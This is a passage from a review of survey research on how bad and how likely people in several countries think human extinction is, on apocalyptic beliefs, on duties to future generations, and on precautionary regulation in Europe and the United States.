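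A campaigner could cite the effect of the reminder as evidence that people would recognise the special badness of extinction if someone drew their attention to it. A sceptic could reply that if the intuition appears only after a prompt, a different prompt might remove it, along with any norm that rests on it.

### How many people think extinction would be bad

Most people think extinction is bad, which is a much weaker judgment than thinking it uniquely bad. In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad when asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad". Respondents also felt strongly that it needed to be prevented (6.01 out of 7) and that humanity had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69).

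*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that put similar questions to 2,147 people. One was in China and provides rare evidence on attitudes to extinction from outside the English-speaking world. The next table compares the Chinese study with the American survey that used the same questions.

| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
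|---|---|---|
| Extinction within 100 years would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction this century | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance at which prevention should be society's top priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose required chance was higher than their own estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% |

As the first row shows, about seven in ten people in each country thought that extinction would be bad, which is encouraging for anyone hoping for a common norm. Still, more people than one might expect did not say it would be bad. The American figure was lower than the 78% in the earlier survey, probably because people could answer "neither".

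Twelve of the 185 Americans and 13 of the 143 Chinese said human extinction would be good, as did 17 of 251 Americans in a later study. These numbers are small enough that a few careless answers would change them noticeably. But the share was between 6% and 10% every time, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Some philosophers have defended the related view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause, so a painless extinction might be no loss.

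Coleman and colleagues also gave the first group of Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. Participants thought the strongest were that all human progress would be lost, that extinction would fail a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain. The first two concern permanent losses. Much like Schubert and colleagues' reminder, the list mentioned the lost future to people who might not have thought of it, so this result need not conflict with the finding that people focus on immediate deaths. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though they tended to consider extinction bad whether or not anyone suffered.

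The Chinese sample is a poor guide to opinion across China. The researchers recruited 202 people from an online panel and excluded 59 who failed an attention check. The remaining 143 had an average age of 35. Comparisons with the American results also need some caution, because the two surveys took place seven months apart and the Americans estimated the chance of extinction over "the next 100 years" while the Chinese estimated it for "this century".

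### How likely people think extinction is

Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that people in collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks and be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was higher, at 15% compared with 5%, though the two countries' estimates did not differ significantly (*p* = .10). In both countries, about three-quarters of participants put the chance at 1% or more. In a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, the median was in the same range, at 6% for this century.

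Other surveys make it hard to take any particular figure seriously. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a review of earlier polls, describes two in which Greenberg asked an identically worded question, each with more than 200 respondents. The median answer was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. The review also cites a 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley of 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, in which 24% put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more. Americans were the most pessimistic, at 30%, according to Reason's *The End is Nigh*.

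Surveys that ask *when* extinction will happen find less pessimism. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. YouGov's *Americans would not bring back dinosaurs* describes a poll of 1,000 American adults in which 21% said that humankind would never go extinct, another 21% thought it would take more than 1,000 years, and 31% were not sure. Apparently, a person can give extinction a 5% chance this century when asked for a percentage, yet not expect it in everyday life.

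### A priority, but rarely the first

Americans gave preventing human extinction a much higher priority when asked about it alone than when asked to rank it against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked only about extinction, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, and guessed that it was spending 2%. When another group ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth.

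| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

Most people did not see the problem as hopeless. In the first group, 92.4% thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The second group rated governments as most able to make a meaningful difference (5.78 out of 7), above companies (4.87) and ordinary citizens (3.04). However, Coleman and colleagues point out that someone may believe that useful measures exist but doubt that anyone can identify them.

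The required chances in the earlier table are the most surprising result. The median American thought that extinction had a 5% chance this century, but that it would need a 30% chance to deserve top priority. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths, even without counting people not yet born. The threshold would therefore look high even for someone who cared only about deaths and not about permanence. It most likely reflects how little people adjust their answers for scale. If so, we cannot infer from it how much they mind the loss of the future.

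A high threshold also does not mean that people would accept a 29% risk of extinction. The question was about what society should put first, and an issue can matter a great deal without coming first. A person might think that hospitals should have the first claim on public money and also that no company should be allowed to take a 1% chance of killing everyone. A ban on dangerous projects would depend on the second kind of judgment. Baron and Leshner's imaginary regulators made that kind of judgment, and they were much stricter.

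### Attempts to change minds by argument

If people rank extinction sixth because they have never thought about its scale, reminding them of it should lead them to give extinction a higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become society's highest priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. People who had just answered for the city should realize that their figure for the world ought to be lower.

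The median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, and the share of people whose threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk fell from 75.1% to 62.7%. Participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). Here the two groups hardly differed, averaging 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who had not.

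In a second attempt, Coleman and colleagues studied another 568 Americans and gave some of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. One example was a volcano that would probably not erupt but could kill thousands, so preparing for it was worthwhile. Of the trainees, 85.4% answered at least two of three practice problems correctly, and the researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

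| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Median chance at which prevention should be the top priority | 22% | 20% |
| People whose required chance was higher than their own estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority compared with other issues (−3 to 3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training backfired in one respect. It did not change the threshold or the priority, but it lowered people's estimates of the probability of extinction, so more of them concluded that extinction was too unlikely to come first. Perhaps learning to estimate probabilities carefully made them notice that their first guess had been too high.

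Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. They acknowledge other explanations, for example that trainees did not know how to apply the lesson about volcanoes to extinction, or that people already reason roughly this way without being taught. But priorities differed so much between their two similar surveys that they do not look fixed, although they may resist arguments. Without any intervention, the average priority was 0.54 in the first experiment, slightly favouring preventing extinction, and −0.68 in the second, slightly favouring the other issues. Both samples were American, came from the same recruitment website and were surveyed within about two months of each other. In the first experiment, everyone had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it materialised, which may have raised the priority they gave it.

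### Expecting the end of the world

These surveys treat extinction as final, but many people believe that something comes afterwards. Coleman and colleagues note that religious accounts of the apocalypse often describe a catastrophic but temporary upheaval, and that the secular idea of a permanent end to the species dates only from the Enlightenment.

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire to measure what people expect. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then a main survey of 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief:

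- how soon the end will come;
- how far humans will cause it;
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much personal influence the respondent has over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

About a third of the Americans thought the world would end within their lifetime. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), that fits national polls, in which 29% to 39% say they are living in the end times. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) reports that the American vice president told an interviewer he "wouldn't be shocked" to be living in the end times, and that Ronald Reagan held similar beliefs.

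These figures are much higher than the estimates of extinction, but the two measure different things. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better.

In the main survey, each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds, the extreme actions included spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

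| Belief | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| God or a supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some control over it | Gave more support to extreme action |
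| It will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk but gave more support to extreme action |

The third row matters most for a shared norm. If someone believes that God has decided when and how the world will end, a treaty to prevent it may seem pointless or even presumptuous. *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, describes these participants as less likely to support preventive measures. But those measures included martial law and revolution, so some of these participants might still support a milder measure, such as a safety inspection.

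The first row contradicts a plausible economic argument. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which people become impatient because they may die and because humanity may die out. Having children partly offsets the first risk, since the children can enjoy what their parents leave behind, but nothing offsets the second. A higher risk of extinction therefore always makes people in the model more inclined to consume now. Billet and colleagues found that Americans who expected the world to end soon wanted more action, although they only had to agree with survey statements and did not have to pay for the action.

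### Who welcomes the end

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more positive about the end than other groups and tended to see it as a necessary step towards a better state. They were also more likely to believe that God would bring it about. Non-religious participants scored very low on both measures. These are differences in average scale scores, so they do not show how many Americans would welcome the end. The closest figure comes from Coleman and colleagues' studies, in which 6% to 10% of participants called extinction good. At least in the 2024 survey, however, the question ruled out any human future, specifying that "no human being will ever live anymore".

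A believer who looks forward to the apocalypse does not necessarily favour extinction. Billet told DW that some people expect a restored Earth afterwards, especially for the righteous. For them the end is not an irreversible loss, because what matters most survives it. They could share everybody else's aversion to permanent harm and disagree only about whether this harm would be permanent. That disagreement is about facts, or at least theology, but it could still prevent people from cooperating.

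Five earlier studies by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, partly support this interpretation. Firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people without that belief. In three of the studies, however, the researchers reminded participants of symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through one's children, works or culture. This kind of immortality depends on humanity's survival, while that of a soul may not. After the reminder, believers became more resistant to evidence that humanity would end.

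The last row of the table puzzled Billet and colleagues, because one would expect people who look forward to the end to do nothing about it. Religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies did not explain the result. The list of extreme actions may explain it, because someone who hopes that a better world will follow the collapse of this one might support overthrowing the government for that reason, without wanting to prevent anything.

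All of this evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that beliefs about the apocalypse cause people to support or oppose a policy. Not every study finds that such beliefs discourage action. The review of climate change attitudes in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-time beliefs as mixed. It mentions a study of mostly young evangelical students in which the apocalypse stood for possible renewal more than outright destruction.

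### Where nobody has asked

No one appears to have tested Parfit's comparison outside Britain and the United States. Schubert and colleagues repeated their experiment with Americans and Oxford students, but it is unknown whether people in other countries also focus on the immediate deaths. On the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, the only data from another country come from 143 participants in China. Estimates of how likely extinction is have also come from Canada and Australia.

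There seem to be no comparable data on how bad people think extinction would be from Africa, Latin America, South Asia, South-East Asia, the Middle East, Russia or continental Europe. The closest African evidence comes from interviews about COVID-19 for *Religion, politics and COVID-19 risk perception among urban residents in Malawi*. Some Christians described the pandemic as a sign that Jesus was about to return, and the researchers linked this belief to a lower sense of risk. This resembles the American finding about divine control, but the interviews cannot show how common the belief is, and they did not cover human extinction.

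Answers might differ most in the regions not yet surveyed. Billet and colleagues surveyed only people from Jewish, Christian, Muslim and secular backgrounds, and Petrova notes that cultures with a cyclical view of time, or a widespread belief in reincarnation, may think quite differently about the end of the world. If worlds end and begin again, human extinction might not be final. Hundreds of millions of Hindus and Buddhists have grown up with such ideas, but no survey has established whether the ideas affect how bad extinction seems to them.

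Evidence from the United States should improve first. ORI's *The End of the World* will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study how people respond to extinction and to the disasters that might cause it. The project has funding from the US National Science Foundation and runs until April 2028. The investigators say they want to allow for people who are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. Researchers elsewhere have asked people in seven countries whether they support the survival of humanity as a principle. Someone could support that principle without thinking extinction any worse than a catastrophe that a fifth of the world's people survived.

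## Surveys of duties to future generations in several countries

Surveys about duties to future generations cover more of the world than surveys about extinction. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,619 people in China, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the United States between November 2024 and January 2025. They concluded that people in all seven countries broadly agree that it is important to prevent irreversible damage and keep civilisation going. If they are right, this is valuable support for a common norm, because most research on irreversible harm comes from rich Western countries.

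### Twelve principles

Participants rated twelve moral principles from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Hiromitsu and colleagues took most of the principles from Western political philosophy. They added authority and purity from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgments, to cover traditions that Western philosophers might have missed.

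| Principle | What people living today should do | Average rating | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | Keep nature and society clean and orderly for future people | 5.21 | Survival |
| Harm principle | Avoid harming future people | 5.10 | Survival |
| Survival of the world | Make sure their actions do not end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | Survival |
| Altruism | Care for future people and promote their well-being | 5.06 | Distributive |
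| Indirect reciprocity | Develop the civilisation they inherited and pass it on | 5.04 | Survival |
| Communitarianism | Treat future people as members of their own community | 5.02 | Survival |
| Recognition | Act in ways that future people will judge to be right | 4.91 | Distributive |
| Sufficiency | Ensure that future people have a satisfactory level of well-being | 4.90 | Distributive |
| Authority | Look after nature and society on behalf of a higher authority | 4.87 | Distributive |
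| Utilitarianism | Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.84 | Distributive |
| Proportionality | Ensure that future people are not disadvantaged without good reason | 4.75 | Survival |
| Equality | Ensure that future people are as well off as they are | 4.71 | Distributive |

The last column shows how Hiromitsu and colleagues grouped the principles after analysing the answers. "Survival Justice" covers avoiding harm and keeping the world going. "Distributive Justice" covers sharing benefits and burdens between generations, and the institutions that make the sharing legitimate. On their account, Survival Justice is a core shared across cultures, while support for Distributive Justice depends more on where people live.

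The national rankings fit this account only in part.

| Country | Highest-rated principle | Lowest-rated principle | Rating of "survival of the world" | Its rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harm principle (4.95) | Proportionality (4.47) | 4.91 | 2 |
| France | Purity (5.18) | Proportionality (4.54) | 5.01 | 2 |
| Japan | Purity (4.68) | Equality (3.97) | 4.60 | 3 |
| China | Purity (5.28) | Proportionality (4.60) | 5.21 | 3 |
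| India | Purity (5.39) | Proportionality (5.02) | 5.13 | 9 |
| UAE | Purity (5.49) | Equality (5.05) | 5.25 | 7 |
| South Africa | Purity (5.51) | Equality (4.84) | 5.27 | 6 |

The duty not to end humanity ranked second or third in four countries but ninth in India. Indians still rated it higher than Americans did, because they rated every principle highly, with only 0.37 points between their highest-rated and lowest-rated principles. Indians therefore appear to care more than Americans about humanity's survival if one compares ratings, but less if one compares ranks.

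Political outlook made little difference to how people rated the survival principles. Across the seven countries, conservatives rated them about 0.05 points lower than other people did, though in India the gap was about a quarter of a point. This is encouraging for an overlapping consensus, since a treaty needs support from more than one political party.

### How solid the common core is

Hiromitsu and colleagues first looked for the two themes with factor analysis, the technique used to identify the dread factor. A single general factor dominated the results, meaning that people who rated one principle highly tended to rate them all highly. All twelve statements favoured some duty to future people, so the ratings could not distinguish deep concern for future people from a tendency to agree with survey statements.

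The analysis produced no stable set of factors in the pooled sample. Two factors met the researchers' criteria in eight smaller groups, such as older Japanese and young South Africans, but their contents varied between groups. None of the eight groups was Indian. Among young Americans, the factor labelled "distributive" combined the survival of the world with equality, and the one labelled "survival" combined the harm principle with utilitarianism and authority.

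The researchers then subtracted each country's average rating, so that general enthusiasm would not affect the map they drew using multidimensional scaling, which places countries with similar preferences close together. Japan was at one end of one axis, and India and the UAE were near the other. The researchers sorted the principles into themes by which end of this axis they were associated with, so Survival Justice consists largely of principles that Japanese participants liked relatively well.

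Because the map covers only seven countries, a correlation has to exceed about .75 to be statistically significant. Of the twelve principles, only purity had a correlation with this axis above that threshold (.77).

The main evidence for a common core is that ratings of the survival principles varied less between countries than ratings of the distributive ones, but most of that difference comes from Japan. The variance of the national averages was 0.079 for the survival principles and 0.128 for the distributive ones. Without Japan, the published averages give variances of 0.047 and 0.052. Japan gave the lowest rating of any country to all twelve principles, but the survival principles are mostly those on which it was closest to the other countries, so grouping the principles this way makes the survival ones look more consistent.

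Ratings of the principle "survival of the world" varied less between countries than those of any other principle, whether Japan was included (0.049) or excluded (0.017). They were also more consistent across countries than ratings of the theme it belongs to.

Another problem is that the Chinese, Indian and UAE samples were mostly urban and highly educated. Of the 498 Chinese participants, 92% lived in cities, 85% had degrees and only two were 65 or older. In the American sample, only about a third lived in cities and a third had degrees. In South Africa, 60% of participants were under 40. Hiromitsu and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for age, education and city residence, but the 42 Chinese participants who lived outside a city are too few to establish what rural Chinese think, even with that adjustment. Across all seven countries combined, city residents gave somewhat higher ratings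 than other people, which may have inflated the results in China, India and the UAE. Young people gave slightly lower ratings, which would have had the opposite effect.

These problems seriously weaken the claim that survival is a distinct part of people's ethics in all cultures. They are less of a problem for the simpler claim that people in these countries, or at least educated city-dwellers in some of them, approve of a duty not to end humanity. Every country's average for that principle was at least 4.60, on a scale where 4 means "somewhat appropriate" and 5 means "appropriate". But people approved of nearly everything on the list, so their approval of humanity's survival does not set it apart from other good causes. The lowest of the 84 national averages was 3.97, for equality in Japan.

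Hiromitsu and colleagues also suggest that societies concentrate on survival as they mature. Japan is their main example, followed by France. Japan scored 0.23 points below the United States on Survival Justice but 0.49 points below it on Distributive Justice. Young Japanese showed the same preference as their elders, which suggests that participants' own ages don't explain it. But a survey of three rich countries, one of which (the United States) does not fit the pattern well, can't establish how societies change over time.

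### Arguments for banning a risky technology

In one of the survey's scenarios, participants imagined that some advanced technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, would benefit people today but harm people in the future, and that their government had proposed a ban on developing it. They ticked every principle they found persuasive as an argument for the ban, or said that none was persuasive. Two other scenarios used the same format for tax increases, one to combat climate change and one to reduce government debt.

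In the technology scenario, the harm principle persuaded the most people across all seven countries (35.9%), followed by the survival of the world (32.9%). Equality persuaded the fewest (21.7%), and 11.2% found nothing persuasive.

| Country | Harm principle persuasive (technology) | Survival of the world persuasive (technology) | Survival of the world persuasive (debt) | Nothing persuasive (technology) |
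|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.7% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| France | 31.3% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Japan | 36.3% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 16.4% |
| China | 36.7% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
| India | 40.4% | 35.6% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| UAE | 39.4% | 33.1% | 29.3% | 6.3% |
| South Africa | 38.8% | 34.1% | 30.2% | 11.4% |

Participants were not asked whether they would accept a ban, so these figures do not measure support for one. Someone might find an argument persuasive and still think the technology's benefits are too great to give up. Participants were also told to imagine that their country was the only one in the world, which removed one of the most common objections to restricting AI, that a rival country would go ahead anyway.

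The debt column helps show what people mean when they endorse humanity's survival. A government can repay its debts, and debt is unlikely to cause human extinction. Yet 28.1% of participants thought that the duty not to end humanity was a persuasive reason to raise taxes and pay down debt, only about five percentage points fewer than for the technology ban. The difference was less than two points in the United States and India, but 13 points in China. Many American and Indian participants may have been expressing a general concern for the future rather than responding to the danger in the scenario. The comparison is rough, though, because people may object to a tax increase and a ban for different reasons.

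### From principle to policy

Participants who found no argument for the technology ban persuasive still approved of the principles. On average, they rated the survival of the world at 4.66, compared with 5.11 among the other participants. Hiromitsu and colleagues infer that such people object to the policy but do not lack moral concern.

Their evidence for this is much better for taxes than for bans. They counted the words people used to explain their answers. In the climate scenario, 18.1% of those who found nothing persuasive mentioned tax, compared with 2.6% of the others. In the technology scenario, only 17 of the 405 unpersuaded people (4.2%) mentioned a ban. The rest may have doubted the prediction of harm, wanted the technology's benefits, or had little to write. The survey therefore shows that people can approve of a principle without finding it a convincing reason for a ban, but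 it does not measure how many would reject the ban itself.

An earlier survey did measure support for policies directly. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (2020), Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019. They asked people how much they cared, on a scale from 0 to 10, about the quality of life of people not yet born, and how far they would support policies to reduce global warming or the national debt for the sake of future people. They told a random subset of participants that the policy would mean higher taxes.

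| Country | Rated their concern at 5 or more out of 10 | Drop in support when the policy meant higher taxes (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 74% | 0.91 |
| Spain | 83% | 1.10 |
| South Korea | 54% | 0.67 |
| China | 95% | 0.25 |

Selfishness is an obvious explanation for the drop, but Fairbrother and colleagues found that distrust mattered too. Trust in institutions such as parliament, the media and universities predicted support for the policies about as well as concern for future people did. Many participants doubted that the policies would help anyone. But people who had heard about taxes also became less confident in government actions unrelated to tax, so some participants may have doubted the policies because they disliked them, rather than the other way around.

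If the same is true of AI, people could agree that nobody should risk humanity's future but still oppose a treaty because they expect governments to break it. They might also hold back because they underestimate how much others care about the future, a possibility that *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) examines.

### Rights for future people

*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence*, reports a survey of 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants widely agreed that the law should protect future people more than it does now. They also favoured granting at least some people who will live in the near and far future legal personhood and standing to bring cases. In some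 imagined cases of national and international lawmaking, they put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today.

This last result goes further than anything in the seven-country survey, where participants could approve of every principle without choosing between them. Earlier studies by Martínez and Winter found support for greater legal protection among more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world and over 1,000 American adults. According to Verfassungsblog, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protected various groups and how much it should.

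The ten-country and seven-country surveys have only the United States, Japan and South Africa in common. The legal survey adds Latin America but leaves out China, India and the Middle East. Their agreement is therefore reassuring, but neither survey replicates the other. Extra legal protection could also mean many things, from limits on public debt to a ban on dangerous research, and a person might want the first without the second.

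### How much weight future people get

People can say that future generations matter and still rank them far below their own families. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) ran three studies with 8,775 people to test whether a short exercise could change this. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach. They then read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week or a century, because "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". Finally, they wrote about what they could do for future people.

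Two of the studies were in the United States. The third tested the exercise in a study of 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants divided 100 points of moral concern among family and friends, strangers, nature and future generations. Those who had not done the exercise gave future generations about 10 points. The exercise added one point, taken mostly from family and friends, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries. The exercise had a larger effect on scores on a questionnaire about concern for future generations, raising the average from about 70 to 76.

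The exercise worked similarly across the five countries, but some participants may just have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. They read that future lives have as much value as present ones and then answered questions about the value of future lives, while the comparison group read nothing. Everyone took part in English, and Law and colleagues found only partial evidence that the questionnaire measured the same thing in every country. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that people in the Philippines and Argentina expressed more concern than people in Australia and the United Kingdom.

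Differences between countries may matter less than differences between individuals. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues analysed surveys of more than 640,000 people and found that national characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in the moral worth people gave to nature and to other humans. They did not study attitudes to future people, but if the pattern is similar, views on duties to future generations would vary mostly within countries.

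### Why concern for the future is not aversion to permanence

A person can care about future generations without being averse to irreversible loss itself. Suppose a government had to either take on debt that would burden the next two generations or let a rare orchid die out. Someone who cares only about the welfare of future people might prefer to lose the orchid, because nobody would be much worse off without it, while someone averse to irreversible loss might prefer the debt, because later generations could pay it off. The two attitudes often support the same choice, such as preventing lasting damage to the climate, but surveys of concern for the future cannot distinguish between them.

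In the bottle exercise, for example, the harm is a cut, which heals, so the exercise asks people to care about harm that is distant in time, whether or not it is permanent. One item in the questionnaire that followed was about reducing "existential and extinction risks", but it was also about promoting sustainable development, and someone who supported that goal could agree with the item without thinking much about extinction. Participants also had to assume that humanity would survive for up to a million years, which ruled out extinction, the most irreversible outcome.

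Caring how well future people live also differs from caring whether they exist. Fairbrother and colleagues found that people were lukewarm about increasing the world's population. A reminder that more people would get the chance to live raised support among Swedes by 0.68 points out of 10 but had almost no effect in South Korea. Someone who wants future people to live well but does not mind how many there are has less reason to regard extinction as a unique loss.

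Only two items in these surveys refer directly to permanence. One is the principle about the survival of the world in the seven-country survey, whose explanation included a warning of "irreversible damage and the destruction of humanity and civilization". No version of the principle described damage from which humanity could recover, so participants may have been reacting to the destruction rather than to its irreversibility. The principle also covers only destruction "because of our actions", so a participant could approve of it without accepting any duty to prevent a natural catastrophe. The questions about extinction that Coleman and colleagues asked in the United States and China did not have this limitation, but they did not isolate permanence either.

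Ipsos' *Global Commons Survey 2024* (2024) asked 22,000 people in 22 countries whether it should be a crime for business leaders or senior officials to approve actions they know are likely to cause damage to nature and the climate that is "widespread, long term or cannot be reversed". On average, 72% agreed across the G20 countries surveyed. Support exceeded 60% everywhere except Saudi Arabia (57%) and Japan (43%).

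This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring support for a rule against irreversible harm, and the support is strong. However, the word "or" means someone could agree because the damage was widespread, even if it would heal within a few years. Ipsos could have separated the two by asking half the participants about damage that cannot be reversed and the other half about equally widespread damage that can.

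Japan's result also fits poorly with the idea that a society focused on survival will support strict rules to protect it. Hiromitsu and colleagues identified Japan as the country that most favoured survival over distribution, yet it was the least willing to punish people for endangering nature. Part of the explanation may be that Japanese participants tend to avoid strong agreement, since they also gave the lowest ratings to all twelve principles.

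## Regional differences in precaution

According to a stereotype, Europeans are cautious about new technology, Americans are comfortable with risk, and Asians differ from both. Wiener (2014), an American legal scholar, collected examples of the claim about Europeans and Americans. Pascal Lamy, then the European Union's trade commissioner, said in 1999 that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, while Europeans refuse to authorise one if there is a chance of risk. In 2004 *The Economist* called Europe "fairly risk-averse" and credited America with a strong risk-taking culture.

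If the stereotype were accurate, a norm against irreversible harm might seem natural to Europeans but look like a European preference to everyone else. Researchers can check the stereotype against both laws and surveys.

### Precaution in international and national law

Governments almost everywhere accept the language of precaution. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, more than 170 of them adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Its fifteenth principle bars governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" from citing a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

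Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The principle does not require them to act, and they can still reject a measure as too expensive. States need only apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Because of the word "or", the principle also covers serious damage that heals, such as an oil spill that clears up within a decade. In a 2009 case against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the Declaration but described the principle as concerning "serious and irreversible damage", which would exclude such a spill.

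The Declaration's near-universal adoption shows that governments with very different traditions accept permanence as a reason for concern, but not how much they would give up to prevent a permanent loss or whether their citizens mind such losses. The summit was originally meant to produce an Earth Charter, a solemn statement of rights and obligations. The Declaration was a compromise, and governments probably found it easier to sign because it left so much open.

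Countries have turned the precautionary principle into quite different rules, even within Europe. According to the OECD, Swedish law requires a company to take precautions unless it shows that its activity poses no risk, whereas courts in Belgium and the Netherlands recognise the principle only if it appears in a legal text. The legal scholar Ferri notes that precaution is a general principle of EU law but that parts of its structure remain unclear. Another legal scholar, Angstadt, suggests that judges could be more explicit about how they interpret the principle.

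Precautionary language has also spread well beyond Europe. South Africa put the principle into its National Environmental Management Act of 1998, and its courts, including the Constitutional Court, have had to apply it. About three-quarters of the world's constitutions address the environment, though courts have so far made little use of many of these provisions. Poorer countries arguably need precaution more, because they often have less access to accurate scientific information, but they also need economic growth more urgently.

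None of this shows how strict one region is compared with another. That requires comparing actual rules for each risk, and no large-scale comparison of this kind appears to exist for Asia, Africa or Latin America. The best evidence covers only Europe and the United States.

### A random sample of risks

The political scientist David Vogel gave the most serious defence of the stereotype that Europe is more cautious than the United States in *The politics of precaution* (2012). He argued that American regulation was stricter than European regulation between 1960 and 1990, and that Europe then took the lead. His evidence was detailed case studies, and other cases might not show the same pattern. For example, a study of only genetically modified food would find Europe much more cautious, but a study of only tobacco might find the opposite.

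In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) reduced this problem by choosing risks at random. They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, mostly academic research on risk perception. They then merged duplicates, dropped risks specific to other regions, and drew 100 from the remaining 2,878.

Two of the researchers then independently scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year counted as +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell. The scores also reflect how early each side acted. If Europe regulated a chemical in 1980 and the United States introduced equally strict rules in 1990, it would score +1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of about 0.29.

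The average across all 100 risks was very close to zero. Europe had become slightly stricter by 2004, but by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The change since the early 1970s was about the same as if three to six of the 100 risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout, or no information | 33 |
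| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |

Of the 21 risks on which Europe became relatively stricter, only five showed the complete reversal that Vogel's account would predict. The United States was significantly stricter on two broad categories of risk, one covering alcohol, tobacco and other drugs and the other covering recreation.

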